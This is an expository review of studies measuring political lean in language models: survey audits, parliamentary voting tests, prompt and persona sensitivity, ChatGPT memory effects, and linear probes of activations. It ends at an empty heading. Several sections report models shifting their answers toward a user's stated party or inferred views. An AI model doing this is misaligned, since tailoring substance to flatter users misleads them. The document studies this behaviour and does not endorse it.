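Lerner and Yvon measured models' perplexity on party manifestos and parliamentary speeches instead of asking the models questions. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. For ten languages, they ranked five families of parties from 0 (least predictable) to 4 (most predictable), so equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. Across five base models and their instruct versions, social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 and nationalists 0.4 to 0.8. Conservatives scored 2.4 to 3.1,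 above the socialist and other left parties in every model. The models thus predicted text from mainstream parties better than text from radical ones, rather than simply favoring the left.

The rankings barely changed between base and instruct versions, and Lerner and Yvon conclude that these differences come from pretraining. This need not contradict Aldahoul and colleagues, who measured something different. A model can assign low probability to nationalist speeches because its pretraining data contained few like them, and later training can still change whether it answers "Support" or "Oppose" to a question about immigration.

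### Three European parliaments and 148,000 Swedish texts

American politics has two large parties, which makes it hard to tell a left-wing lean from support for the Democratic Party. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) used votes on 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, which all have many parties. The researchers gave the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often argues for it. They tested eight general models, of which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini are the best known, as well as one model built for Norwegian and one for Spanish. The general models were small or old by 2026 standards.

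Chen and colleagues placed the models using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate each party from 0 to 10 on two scales. One runs from the economic left to the economic right, and the other from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they predicted each party's ratings with a regression fitted to the other parties, the predictions accounted for 81–97% of the variation.

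They summarise the results as centre-left on economics and progressive on social questions. That seems right for Norway, where the models fall near the Labour Party and its allies. The Dutch scores fit less well because they are central. The models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic scale and 5 to 6 on the social one, where the progressive Dutch parties scored between 1 and 2. In Spain the models were closest to the centre-left PSOE and two Catalan parties.

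Regression tends to predict average ratings for any voter whose pattern resembles none of the parties, so the central Dutch scores could reflect inconsistent votes, as in Congress. Counting how often the models agreed with each party avoids this problem. In all three countries, the models voted with left-wing parties most often and with the far right least often. But if left-wing parties support more motions than others do, a model that readily answers "for" will agree with them more often, whatever the motions propose.

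Chen and colleagues' other experiment keeps each motion the same but adds a party's name to the prompt. Their index is the change in a model's support, in percentage points. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 unattributed motions, but only 540 when told that they come from the Spanish far-right party Vox, the index is −6. Most models, especially GPT-4o mini, supported motions less when they were attributed to a right-wing party. Names of left-wing parties produced smaller and less consistent changes. Because the motions are identical, a tendency to answer "for" can't explain the difference. But a party's name does carry information, since "stricter checks at the border" may reasonably suggest a harsher policy when Vox proposes it.

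*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues in Sweden's 2026 election. This produced just over 148,000 texts, which matches three for every combination of model, task and issue. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral toward the proposal it discussed and compared the results with the parties' stated positions.

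Karlgren (2026) reported in *Forskare* that five of six models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender, while the model behind ChatGPT mostly wrote neutral and balanced texts. The article's headline described the chatbots as supporters of Sweden's Centre Party, which overstates the results. Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, said that they don't show support for any party. A model can have a central average because it takes central positions, stays neutral, or takes opposing sides on different issues.

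The Chalmers result need not conflict with the American voter survey. Sweden and the United States have different political centers, and a model can balance opposing views in an essay but not when it must choose between "Support" and "Oppose".

### How much depends on the wording and the format

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether their survey results depended on the instruction to pretend to be a voter. They measured agreement between answers to the original and altered prompts with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when all answers match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. Changing "pretend" to "imagine" or a similar verb gave an average κ of about 0.77. Removing the role gave 0.72, and asking the model to answer "as an LLM" gave 0.62.

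They describe the positions as essentially unchanged by the choice of verb, which is a generous reading because a κ of 0.7 means that about 15% of answers change for a model whose answers are evenly split. The averages also cover only the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the questions under every prompt. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5 Turbo gave no usable answers when the prompt left out the word "pretend". GLM 5 Turbo, one of the most liberal "voters" in the main results, has a measurable position on these questions only when the prompt gives it a role.

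Forced choice was an early target of criticism. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues in which models gave substantively different answers when they had to pick an option than when they could write freely. Most questionnaires also offer no way to decline. A middle option such as "maybe" doesn't solve this, because it can mean a moderate view, uncertainty or a refusal.

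Wachter and colleagues therefore treated refusal as something to measure. They collected open answers to 105 prompts, used another model to sort them into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer", and fitted an item response model in two stages. The first estimates how likely a model is to decline each question:

$$\Pr(\text{decline}) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)\big)$$

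Here $\theta$ describes the model, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ describe question $i$. The second stage estimates left-right lean from the questions the model answered, which remedies the problem abstentions pose for ordinary roll-call scaling. To calibrate the scale, Wachter and colleagues trained liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B. The original versions mostly avoided taking sides and showed little lean. Both models are old, so the method needs testing on current ones.

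The Political Compass Test shows how much scoring can matter. Many audits have used this online questionnaire of 62 statements, which places respondents on an economic axis and a social one, each from −10 to +10. The scoring formula is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the scores. On answer sets not used in the fitting, their formula was typically off by less than 0.004 points.

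They found that 18 statements affect only the economic score and 43 only the social score. One, about monopolies, affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47, so a few unstable answers can distort the economic score more.

Random answers land at the centre on average, which makes a weak model look centrist. Debevc and colleagues found this for the smallest of the eight models they tested. A model that always chooses the first option gets a more misleading score. With the options in their usual order, it answers "Strongly Disagree" every time, and Debevc and colleagues calculate that this scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which is clearly authoritarian.

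Törnberg and Schimmel disagree about the direction. They classified the statements by hand and found that, on the social axis, agreement is the right-wing answer for 25 statements and the left-wing answer for only 10. By that count, a respondent who rejects every statement should look libertarian. Either way, a model's answering habits can change its score substantially, regardless of the statements' content.

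Debevc and colleagues' solution is to vary the question systematically. They sampled 300 combinations of language (14 in all), instructions, answer labels and option order, and split the variance of a model's score $C$ into two parts, where $s$ stands for one combination:

$$\text{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}[C \mid s]\big] + \text{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

The first part is the model's uncertainty about its answers when the prompt stays the same. The second is the change in its average score from one prompt to another. An audit that uses a single prompt can't estimate the second part. Averaged over the whole design, most of the models still leaned left and libertarian, but their scores shifted substantially with the language, the instructions, the answer format, and whether a model wrote a free answer before choosing an option.

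### How much depends on the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel found that a sentence about the asker also changed models' answers. They first gave six models three questionnaires with no introduction: the Political Compass, 25 items from a Pew Research Center quiz, and more than 1,500 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. All six models leaned left on all three. On the 1,540 panel questions for which Pew had answers from both parties' supporters, the models were closer to Democrats 57–63% of the time. They then took the two shorter questionnaires and the 500 panel questions that divided the parties most, and repeated them under six conditions. The experiment produced 30,990 responses in total.

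The distance between a model's answer and a party's is the number of steps between them along the answer options, divided by the largest possible number of steps. If a model picks the first of four options and all Republicans pick the third, the distance is 2/3. The models' answers moved an average of 0.081 closer to those of Republicans when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but only 0.010 closer to those of Democrats when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. On the Political Compass, the conservative introduction moved five of the six models to the right of the midpoint, while GPT-4o stayed on the left.

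Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the imbalance to models responding as if to a left-leaning listener when the prompt doesn't say who is asking. They asked the models what the person behind each of 30 very partisan questions wanted to hear. The models chose the Democrats' answer 75% of the time when the person wasn't introduced, 87% for the self-described progressive and 19% for the conservative. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unnamed asker mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar.

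This evidence is less decisive than it looks. The same prompt asked for both the expected answer and the model's own, so a model that favours an answer might attribute it to the asker too. The models also rated the unnamed asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that models further left without an introduction moved further right with the conservative introduction (a correlation of 0.80). But there are only six models, and if the conservative introduction moves them all to roughly the same position, those that start further left must move further.

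The wording "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is also ambiguous, because it could work partly as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes.

A follow-up experiment by the same team is the best test of how much the default lean depends on an imagined academic. The team introduced the asker as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" and measured how far the models' answers were from Democrats' answers on the 30 most partisan questions. The retiree and the ordinary American moved the models away from Democrats by about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican, and the student made almost no difference. If the models leaned left mainly to suit a researcher, replacing the researcher with a retiree should have had a much larger effect. The experiment shows that models adapt to a declared partisan, but not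 that this adaptation accounts for most of their lean when the asker declares no partisanship.

Few people tell a chatbot which party they support, but a chatbot with memory may have plenty of clues from earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers report an audit of ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension asked ChatGPT the same questions through each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote.

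Two AI models then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory. Because ChatGPT rarely answers a question the same way twice, the researchers used the gap between two answers in the same memory setting as a baseline. The gap between answers with and without memory was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations.

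These effects are small, and the researchers call the analysis preliminary. Out of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, only two openly recommended a candidate, both with memory on. Individual answers can change much more than the average. A Michigan Democrat who asked about the Senate race received an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. The Algorithms+Elections Project used open questions, while Törnberg and Schimmel used multiple choice, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Still, ordinary personalisation seems to change answers far less than an explicit statement of party does.

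### Are these the answers that users get?

Aldahoul and colleagues accept that their estimates depend on the role and instructions in the prompt. They argue that the measurements are still relevant because users also encounter the model in some context. Anyone who uses the same kind of prompt would encounter the same lean.

This is a good defence of measuring behaviour in context, but the contexts need to resemble real use. People seldom ask a chatbot to pretend to be a voter and reply in one word. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore took 1,019 political conversations between Americans and older versions of ChatGPT, gave the opening questions to five newer models, and had three AI judges label the replies. They kept the 883 conversations for which all three judges returned valid labels.

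Most replies were neutral, from 64% for Mistral Large 3 to 81% for the original ChatGPT answers. Liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for every model, by 6 percentage points for the original answers, 7 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24 for Mistral Large 3. Grok had the highest share of conservative replies (13%) and a fairly high share of liberal ones (20%), so it comes closer than most models to having liberal and conservative positions that offset each other. Some of its conservative replies came from a group of 66 prompts about alternative histories of Nazi Germany.

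The judges agreed with each other only moderately (κ = 0.38), and all three came from companies whose models had written some of the replies. If the judges lean left, they may also have labelled some liberal answers as neutral. The replies leaned in the same direction as the voter survey results, but less strongly. In the survey, every model fell on the Democratic side and many resembled strong Democrats, whereas in these conversations the same kind of model was neutral at least six times out of ten. An auditor who knew only the survey scores would have predicted far more partisan replies than users would have received.

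## Can a legislator's position be read from a model's activations?

A linear probe works on a model's activations, so the model doesn't have to state a position. If the probe can predict a senator's voting record from the activations that the senator's name produces, those activations must contain information about the senator's politics.

### How a linear probe works

A researcher starts with prompts that have known labels, such as one prompt for each member of Congress, with the member's DW-NOMINATE score as the label. The model processes each prompt, and the researcher saves the activation at one chosen place, for example a single attention head at the last token. For each member $i$, this gives a list of numbers $x_i$ to go with the label $y_i$. Ridge regression then finds the weights $\theta$ that make the following total, called the loss, as small as possible:

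$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i-\theta^\top x_i\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The prediction $\theta^\top x_i$ is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight. The first part of the loss grows when predictions are wrong. The second part grows with the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much this part adds to the loss.

Suppose that activations have only two numbers and that there are four members to learn from:

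| Member | First number | Second number | True score | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 | −0.62 | −0.6 |
| B | −1 | −2 | −0.90 | −0.8 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.6 |

In this tidy example, each weight has its own formula: multiply each member's number by the member's score, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared numbers plus $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$,

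$$\theta_1=\frac{4.4}{10+1}=0.4, \qquad \theta_2=\frac{2.2}{10+1}=0.2$$

so the prediction for member C is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. Without the penalty, the weights would be 0.44 and 0.22.

The two weights define an arrow, called the political direction, that goes two steps along the first number for every step along the second. An activation that moves along the arrow gets a more conservative score. If it moves at right angles to the arrow, say by +1 on the first number and −2 on the second, its score stays the same, because 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.

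Fitting the training data is weak evidence that a probe works, so the researcher tests it on members it hasn't seen. Suppose members E, F and G have activations (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The probe predicts scores of −0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. If their true scores are −0.35, 0.50 and 0.45, the probe ranks E correctly but swaps F and G. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the true scores. It is 1 when the orders match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In this example it is 0.5.

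The penalty matters more with real activations. A head in Llama-2-7b-chat produces 128 numbers, and half of Congress provides fewer than 300 examples, so ordinary regression would partly fit noise in the training data. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, calls the penalty crucial for this reason. When Kim and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, the best rank correlation on unseen members rose from 0.80 to 0.85 in Llama-2-7b-chat. In another model, setting $\lambda$ to 1,000 lowered the best correlation to 0.69.

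### 552 politicians and 1,024 heads

Kim and colleagues used the DW-NOMINATE scores of the president and the members of the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), 552 people in all. They chose that Congress because it ended before Llama 2's training data did. In their prompt, the user asks the model to "Generate a statement by [NAME], a politician in the United States", and the assistant's reply already begins "In 2019, [NAME] said that". The researchers recorded the activations right after these words. The prompts differed only in the name, so the probe had to rely on what the model had learned about each person.

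They trained one probe for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and did the same for two other models of similar size. For each head, they randomly split the politicians in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two rank correlations. They also averaged the predictions from the 32 best heads and tried a small neural network in place of the regression, in case the relationship was nonlinear.

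| Model | Best head | Layer of best head (of 32) | Average of 32 best heads | Best nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 15 | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 16 | 0.864 | 0.841 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 24 | 0.885 | 0.872 |

These correlations are high, but the three models are not independent evidence because Vicuna is a retrained version of Llama 2. A probe that detected only a member's party, and ordered members at random within each party, would still have a rank correlation of 0.75 if the parties were equal in size and didn't overlap.

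The signal is also widespread. Averaging the 512 best heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, half of all the heads in the model, still gave 0.848.

The nonlinear probes did about as well as the linear ones, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that the model represents ideology as a direction. The comparison is a fairly weak test of whether the representation is nonlinear, because a flexible network is unlikely to learn a complicated pattern from 276 examples. It does show that a linear probe performs almost as well in practice.

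Some of the 1,024 heads will do well by luck, so picking the best ones could make a useless method look good. Kim and colleagues checked this by shuffling the scores among the politicians and repeating the procedure. The correlations were only 0.14 to 0.16, so luck explains very little of the 0.85 correlation.

They also distorted the scores by replacing each score $y$ with $\sin(10y)$, which rises and falls several times between the far left and the far right. If activations held enough information to fit any label, the probes should have predicted this one well too, but their best correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.56. Party may explain part of even these correlations, because the distorted labels can still differ between typical Democrats and typical Republicans. For example, a member at −0.4 gets a new label of 0.76, and one at 0.5 gets −0.96.

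Cubing the scores keeps their order but moves moderates closer together. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.03, while 0.8 becomes 0.51. The rank correlations hardly changed, but the share of variation the predictions explained fell from about 0.82 to about 0.61. The activations therefore fit the original spacing of the scores better than the cubed spacing, which rank correlations alone could not have shown.

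### Could the model have memorised the scores?

DW-NOMINATE scores are public and may well be in a model's training data. To test whether the probes captured anything more general, Kim and colleagues applied them without retraining to the 400 most popular US news outlets rated by Ad Fontes Media. That company has at least three analysts, including one each from the left, centre and right, rate an outlet's articles. The prompt asked for a statement from a US news source, and the reply began with the outlet's name and "reported that".

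The 32-head average correlated with the outlets' ratings at 0.798 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.764 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.720 in Vicuna-7b. News outlets don't vote in Congress, so memorised voting scores can't explain these correlations. The simplest explanation is that the models represent something Fox News and a conservative senator have in common, and that the probes detect it.

The direction works better in some countries than in others. Kim and colleagues tested the Llama 2 probes on 411 parties outside the United States, using the Manifesto Project's left-right scores, which are based on party programmes. The correlation was 0.531 overall, 0.92 in New Zealand and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but it was negative in some countries. Each national figure rests on only a few parties, so the exact values mean little. Still, if the direction works in English-speaking democracies but fails elsewhere,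 it is unlikely to be a universal left-right scale.

In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, with labels from a NOMINATE scaling of that parliament's votes. The best heads reached 0.415 in Llama 2, 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.458 in Qwen 2.5 7B, well below the figures for Congress. Scores for members of Congress from the same years were 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data doesn't explain the gap. Nourji suggests that European members probably appear less often in the English text on which these models trained. A probe may therefore do badly because the model has learned little about the people, even if it represents left and right well.

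The heads that best predicted American legislators' scores also tended to best predict those of European legislators. Across all the heads in a model, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.85 to 0.92. Nourji concludes that the models' internal representations of the two political systems share part of their structure, though a control task that used only politicians' names also showed some of this overlap.

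### Reading party from tweets

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used politicians' tweets instead of their names. The dataset had 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from September 2016 to February 2023, each labelled with the author's party. Tam ran every tweet through the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the residual stream at the last token. At each layer, Tam trained a logistic regression, which predicts a probability instead of a score, to distinguish Republican tweets from Democratic ones.

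Tam measured success with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Suppose three Republican tweets score 0.30, 0.10 and −0.05, and three Democratic tweets score 0.05, −0.10 and −0.20. The Republican tweet scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores would give about 0.5.

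In the lowest layers, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It then rose, passing 0.92 at layer 14 and staying above that level through the last layer. At layer 18, which Tam chose for later experiments, projecting the tweets onto the direction gave an AUC of 0.945. The cross-validated AUC, measured on tweets held out of the probe's training, was 0.935. The average scores of the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart.

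When Tam simply asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. The two figures are not in the same units. Many tweets have no partisan content, such as the "Happy Festivus" that Senator Rand Paul posts every December, and these lower accuracy more than they lower the AUC. Suppose that a third of each party's tweets are like this, that the probe gives them all the same middling score, and that it sorts the rest perfectly. Only pairs with two uninformative tweets, one pair in nine, then come down to a coin flip:

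$$\text{AUC} = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{9} = 0.944, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = 0.833$$

An AUC of about 0.94 can thus correspond to an accuracy of about 83%, which is still much better than 64.4%. Tam concludes that the model encodes far more partisan information than its answers reveal. The activations certainly contain the information, but the probe learned from well over 100,000 labelled examples, whereas the model answered without any, and the probe may rely on cues that play no part in the model's answers. A classifier trained on the words of the same tweets, without a language model, would show how much of the result depends on the model's processing.

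### Votes place people, tweets show how partisans talk

Tam argues that tweets make better labels than voting scores because language models produce language, and voting scores don't measure how partisans use it. The tweet probe was also trained on political language, while Kim and colleagues trained their probes on 552 prompts that differed only in a name.

However, party labels do not distinguish the conservative Democrat Joe Manchin from the progressive Elizabeth Warren, although their votes put them far apart. A high score on the tweet probe means that a text is easy to recognise as Republican. A slogan that every Republican repeats could score higher than a more radical proposal that few of them mention. Voting scores distinguish moderates from radicals, so a probe trained on them might learn how far apart legislators' positions are.

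Both kinds of label describe a person rather than a policy position. A member's voting score is the same whether the subject is taxes or abortion, and a tweet about a baseball game counts as Republican if a Republican wrote it. An auditor who wants to know where a model places the abolition of the estate tax needs labels for statements. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, came closer to this with a public dataset of 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. Their best probe, on a single attention head of Llama 3.1 8B, classified 90% of them correctly. But two categories can't show whether one conservative position is further right than another.

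### Where in the network the signal appears

Most studies find that the political signal becomes strong around the middle of the network. In the three models Kim and colleagues tested, many attention heads in roughly layers 10 to 20 reached correlations of about 0.8. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) reports the same pattern in two other models with about seven billion parameters each. It also reports that early layers capture word patterns and the last layers mainly affect fluency.

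The exact layer depends on whether a study measures the residual stream or individual attention heads. The residual stream is cumulative, so partisan information that reaches the last token tends to stay there, which fits the plateau Tam found from layer 14 onward. A head's activation contains only what that head is moving at that layer, so results can vary widely between heads. In the model Tam used, Gurgurov and colleagues found their best head in layer 30 of 32, and others with an accuracy above 80% in layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31.

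The probe does poorly in the lowest layers partly because it reads only the last token. Before any attention head has acted, the vector there represents that token alone, so if a tweet ends with a full stop, no probe could find the author's party in that vector. The early rise in AUC therefore partly reflects attention heads moving information to the end of the tweet. Tam attributes the poor results to the lowest layers capturing little beyond surface cues in the wording, but those layers may already represent the political meaning of individual words at the words' own positions.

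### Newer models

The result also holds in newer models of about the same size. Nourji repeated the congressional experiment and got the same 0.854 for Llama 2, along with 0.881 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.833 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 2 9B.

Zhang extended the method to Qwen3-VL, a newer model that processes images as well as text. Zhang trained a probe on text about members of Congress, applied it to 550 of their official portraits and 1,367 images from their Twitter accounts, and reports that the political direction carries over from text to images. However, if the model can recognise a senator's face, a portrait may identify the senator much as a name would.

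These are all small models by the standards of late 2026, and most date from 2023 or 2024. Tam warns that larger or newer models may spread the same information over several layers or arrange it differently. The method would work on any model with published weights, but the computing resources it needs grow quickly. The activations for the tweets took up 6.6 terabytes even with a model of eight billion parameters.

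### Can the probe score what a model writes for itself?

An audit has to score the model when it isn't speaking as someone else, but the probes described so far mostly scored named speakers or text by politicians. Kim and colleagues tried this by having the models write essays on policy issues and applying the lawmaker probes to each word. In Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe on a head in layer 16 scored "a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body" as liberal and "immigration can cause problems" as conservative. The researchers coloured the words by score and judged by eye that the pattern made sense, leaving a systematic evaluation to future work. A proper test would have people rate the passages without seeing the colours, because readers can easily find a political meaning in a phrase once its colour suggests one.

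Kim and colleagues also averaged the scores over 90 essays per model on nine divisive topics, written without instructions to take a side. The averages were slightly right of zero, at 0.05 for Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b and 0.14 for Mistral-7b-instruct. But when the same models completed short statements beginning "I believe that", GPT-4o rated the results as leaning liberal on average. The two tasks differ, so both findings may be correct, but an auditor who looked only at the probe would have called all three models slightly conservative.

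The tweet probe shows the same problem more clearly. On its scale, Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086. The 84 unfinished phrases that Tam gave to the instruct model, on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak, averaged 0.169. They therefore scored as more Republican than the average Republican tweet, even though the model completed them in a balanced way. Tam concludes that the offset doesn't reflect a political stance.

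One likely cause is that the probe learned to separate tweets from other tweets, and an unfinished phrase differs from a tweet in length, style and format, any of which could move the score. An auditor can reduce the problem by comparing texts of the same kind, such as two sentences that differ only in whether they support or oppose a tax. Subtracting one score from the other then removes any shift that affects both sentences equally.

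## Is the direction ideology, or something that goes along with it?

Comparing two similar texts removes an offset that both share, but it doesn't help if the direction measures something other than ideology. Members of Congress with conservative voting records are nearly all Republicans. Their familiar names, favourite topics and phrasing also set them apart from Democrats. A probe that detected any of these would predict DW-NOMINATE scores fairly well.

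Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept in its name. A high correlation doesn't establish it, because a probe for party or topic could produce one too. Researchers have to look for cases in which a probe for ideology would give different results from a probe for party or topic.

| Rival to ideology | What a measure of ideology should do |
|---|---|
| Party | Put members in the right order within each party |
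| Names and reputations | Score positions correctly when no known person holds them |
| Author | Work on people who are absent from the training data |
| Topic and style | Separate opposite positions on the same topic |
| Truth | Give true and false statements the same score when neither is political |
| Memorisation by the probe | Do much better on real labels than on meaningless ones |

### How well would party alone do?

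We rank the members from most liberal to most conservative and express each rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. Democrats make up a share $p$ of the members and Republicans a share $q$, and every Democrat is to the left of every Republican. A probe that detects party perfectly and nothing else would place all the Democrats below all the Republicans but order the members of each party at random.

The rank correlation is the covariance between the predicted and true ranks, divided by the variance of the ranks. Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12. A random order within each party adds nothing to the covariance on average, so all of it comes from the gap between the parties. The average Democrat has a rank of $p/2$ and the average Republican $(1+p)/2$, a gap of exactly 1/2 whatever the sizes of the parties. This gap produces a covariance of $pq \times (1/2)^2$, so

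$$\rho = \frac{pq/4}{1/12} = 3pq$$

The correlation is 0.75 when the parties are equal in size and 0.74 when they split 55–45. The formula assumes a large legislature. With only two members in each party, the four possible orders have correlations of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.8.

A probe that also gets members partly in order within their parties scores higher than one that only separates the parties. If its rank correlation within each party is $r$, its overall correlation for parties of equal size is $0.75 + 0.25r$. Kim and colleagues' best Llama 2 head scored 0.854, which implies an $r$ of about 0.42. This estimate is rough, and $r$ would be higher if the probe placed some members in the wrong party. On these assumptions, the probe detects something beyond party, but it orders members within a party far less accurately than the overall score suggests.

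A simple party label, which requires no language model, does even better than the random-order probe. If every Democrat gets a 0 and every Republican a 1, tied members share an average rank, and the correlation with the true order is $\sqrt{3pq}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two parties' shares of members. For equal parties that is 0.87, higher than the best single head in any of the three models that Kim and colleagues tested. The comparison slightly favors the label, because the probe rarely gives two members the same score and so loses accuracy whenever it orders them wrongly.

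The share of variation explained has the same weakness. Suppose that the parties average −0.4 and 0.5, and that members have a standard deviation of 0.15 around their own party's average, which are round figures close to those of recent Congresses. Party alone then explains

$$\frac{0.45^2}{0.45^2+0.15^2} = 0.90$$

of the variation in scores, more than the 0.82 that the best Llama 2 head explained.

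It is therefore easy to mistake evidence about party for evidence about ideology. *Filtering Context Mitigates Scarcity and Selection Bias in Political Ideology Prediction* (2023) describes a model that learned a representation of congressional speeches. The second principal component of that representation separated Democrats from Republicans with few exceptions, and the model's scores matched DW-NOMINATE with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. The paper concludes from these results that the representation is ideological and the scores are accurate. But when the parties barely overlap, a model that had learned only party labels could have produced both results.

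Correlations within each party would be much more informative, but Kim and colleagues report only correlations across both parties together. The closest available evidence comes from a model's answers instead of its activations. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) used a language model to score US senators' ideology and compared the scores with people's ratings. The model's scores agreed with the ratings better than DW-NOMINATE did, both across the whole Senate and within each party. In a regression predicting the ratings from both measures, dropping the model's scores reduced the fit more than dropping DW-NOMINATE. Language models can thus distinguish between members of the same party in their answers, though these distinctions may follow reputation more closely than votes.

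A within-party test would also need better labels. Kim and colleagues used members of the 2019–2021 Congress, in which NOMINATE placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez near the middle of her party. A probe that correctly put her on the far left would be scored as less accurate. Human ratings, or the scores from Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's unfolding model, would provide a second standard.

Researchers should also report results for the two parties separately. *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis* (2010) compared scores based on the language of political speeches with George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote among each speaker's constituents. The scores rose quickly with Bush's share where it was low, mostly among Democrats, and more slowly where it was high. The paper suggests that language and ideology may be related differently in each party. If the same is true of activations, a political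 direction could distinguish moderate from progressive Democrats but reveal little about differences among Republicans.

### What happens when the prompt contains only a name?

Nourji tested how much of the probe's success depends on politicians' names. As a control, Nourji gave the model the name of a member of Congress and asked it to output only the name with its characters reversed, a task unrelated to politics. Nourji then trained new probes on the activations from this task, still using DW-NOMINATE scores as labels.

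| Prompt | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by a member of Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Reverse the letters of the same member's name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Statement by a member of the European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The name alone gave correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, close to the 0.75 of a probe that detects only party. Many of the names probably activate what the models have learned about these people, whatever the task. Names can also hint at gender or ethnicity, and the parties differ in their mix of both. Asking for a political statement raised the correlation by 0.08 to 0.20.

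In an audit, a model that writes "Elizabeth Warren introduced the bill" may get a more left-leaning score because of her name, even though the sentence expresses no political view. Nourji concludes that the probes don't separate an abstract representation of ideology from the politician's identity, and suggests further controls with the names of people who aren't politicians. An auditor could also describe an invented senator only by positions, such as votes to abolish the estate tax and expand offshore drilling, and check whether the probe scores the senator as conservative.

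Zhang interprets the overlap between names, parties and positions differently. If a probe trained on politicians' names also works on statements and images, the model may represent identity, party and ideology along one shared direction, and separating them would misdescribe the model. In Qwen3-VL, the probe's scores for politicians' official portraits correlated at 0.54 with their voting scores. For images the politicians had posted on Twitter, with scores averaged for each politician, the correlation was 0.58.

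Zhang accepts that the model may recognise some of the faces. Even if it doesn't, a portrait shows gender, race and age, and a photograph of a rally may contain a party's slogan. Neither correlation is high enough to show that the direction measures more than party. The shared direction may well exist, but it would make the audit harder, because one score could reflect who is speaking, their party or what they propose. Zhang suggests a useful reverse test: learn a direction from party manifestos and check whether it identifies politicians' parties from their names or portraits.

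### Do European politics use the same direction?

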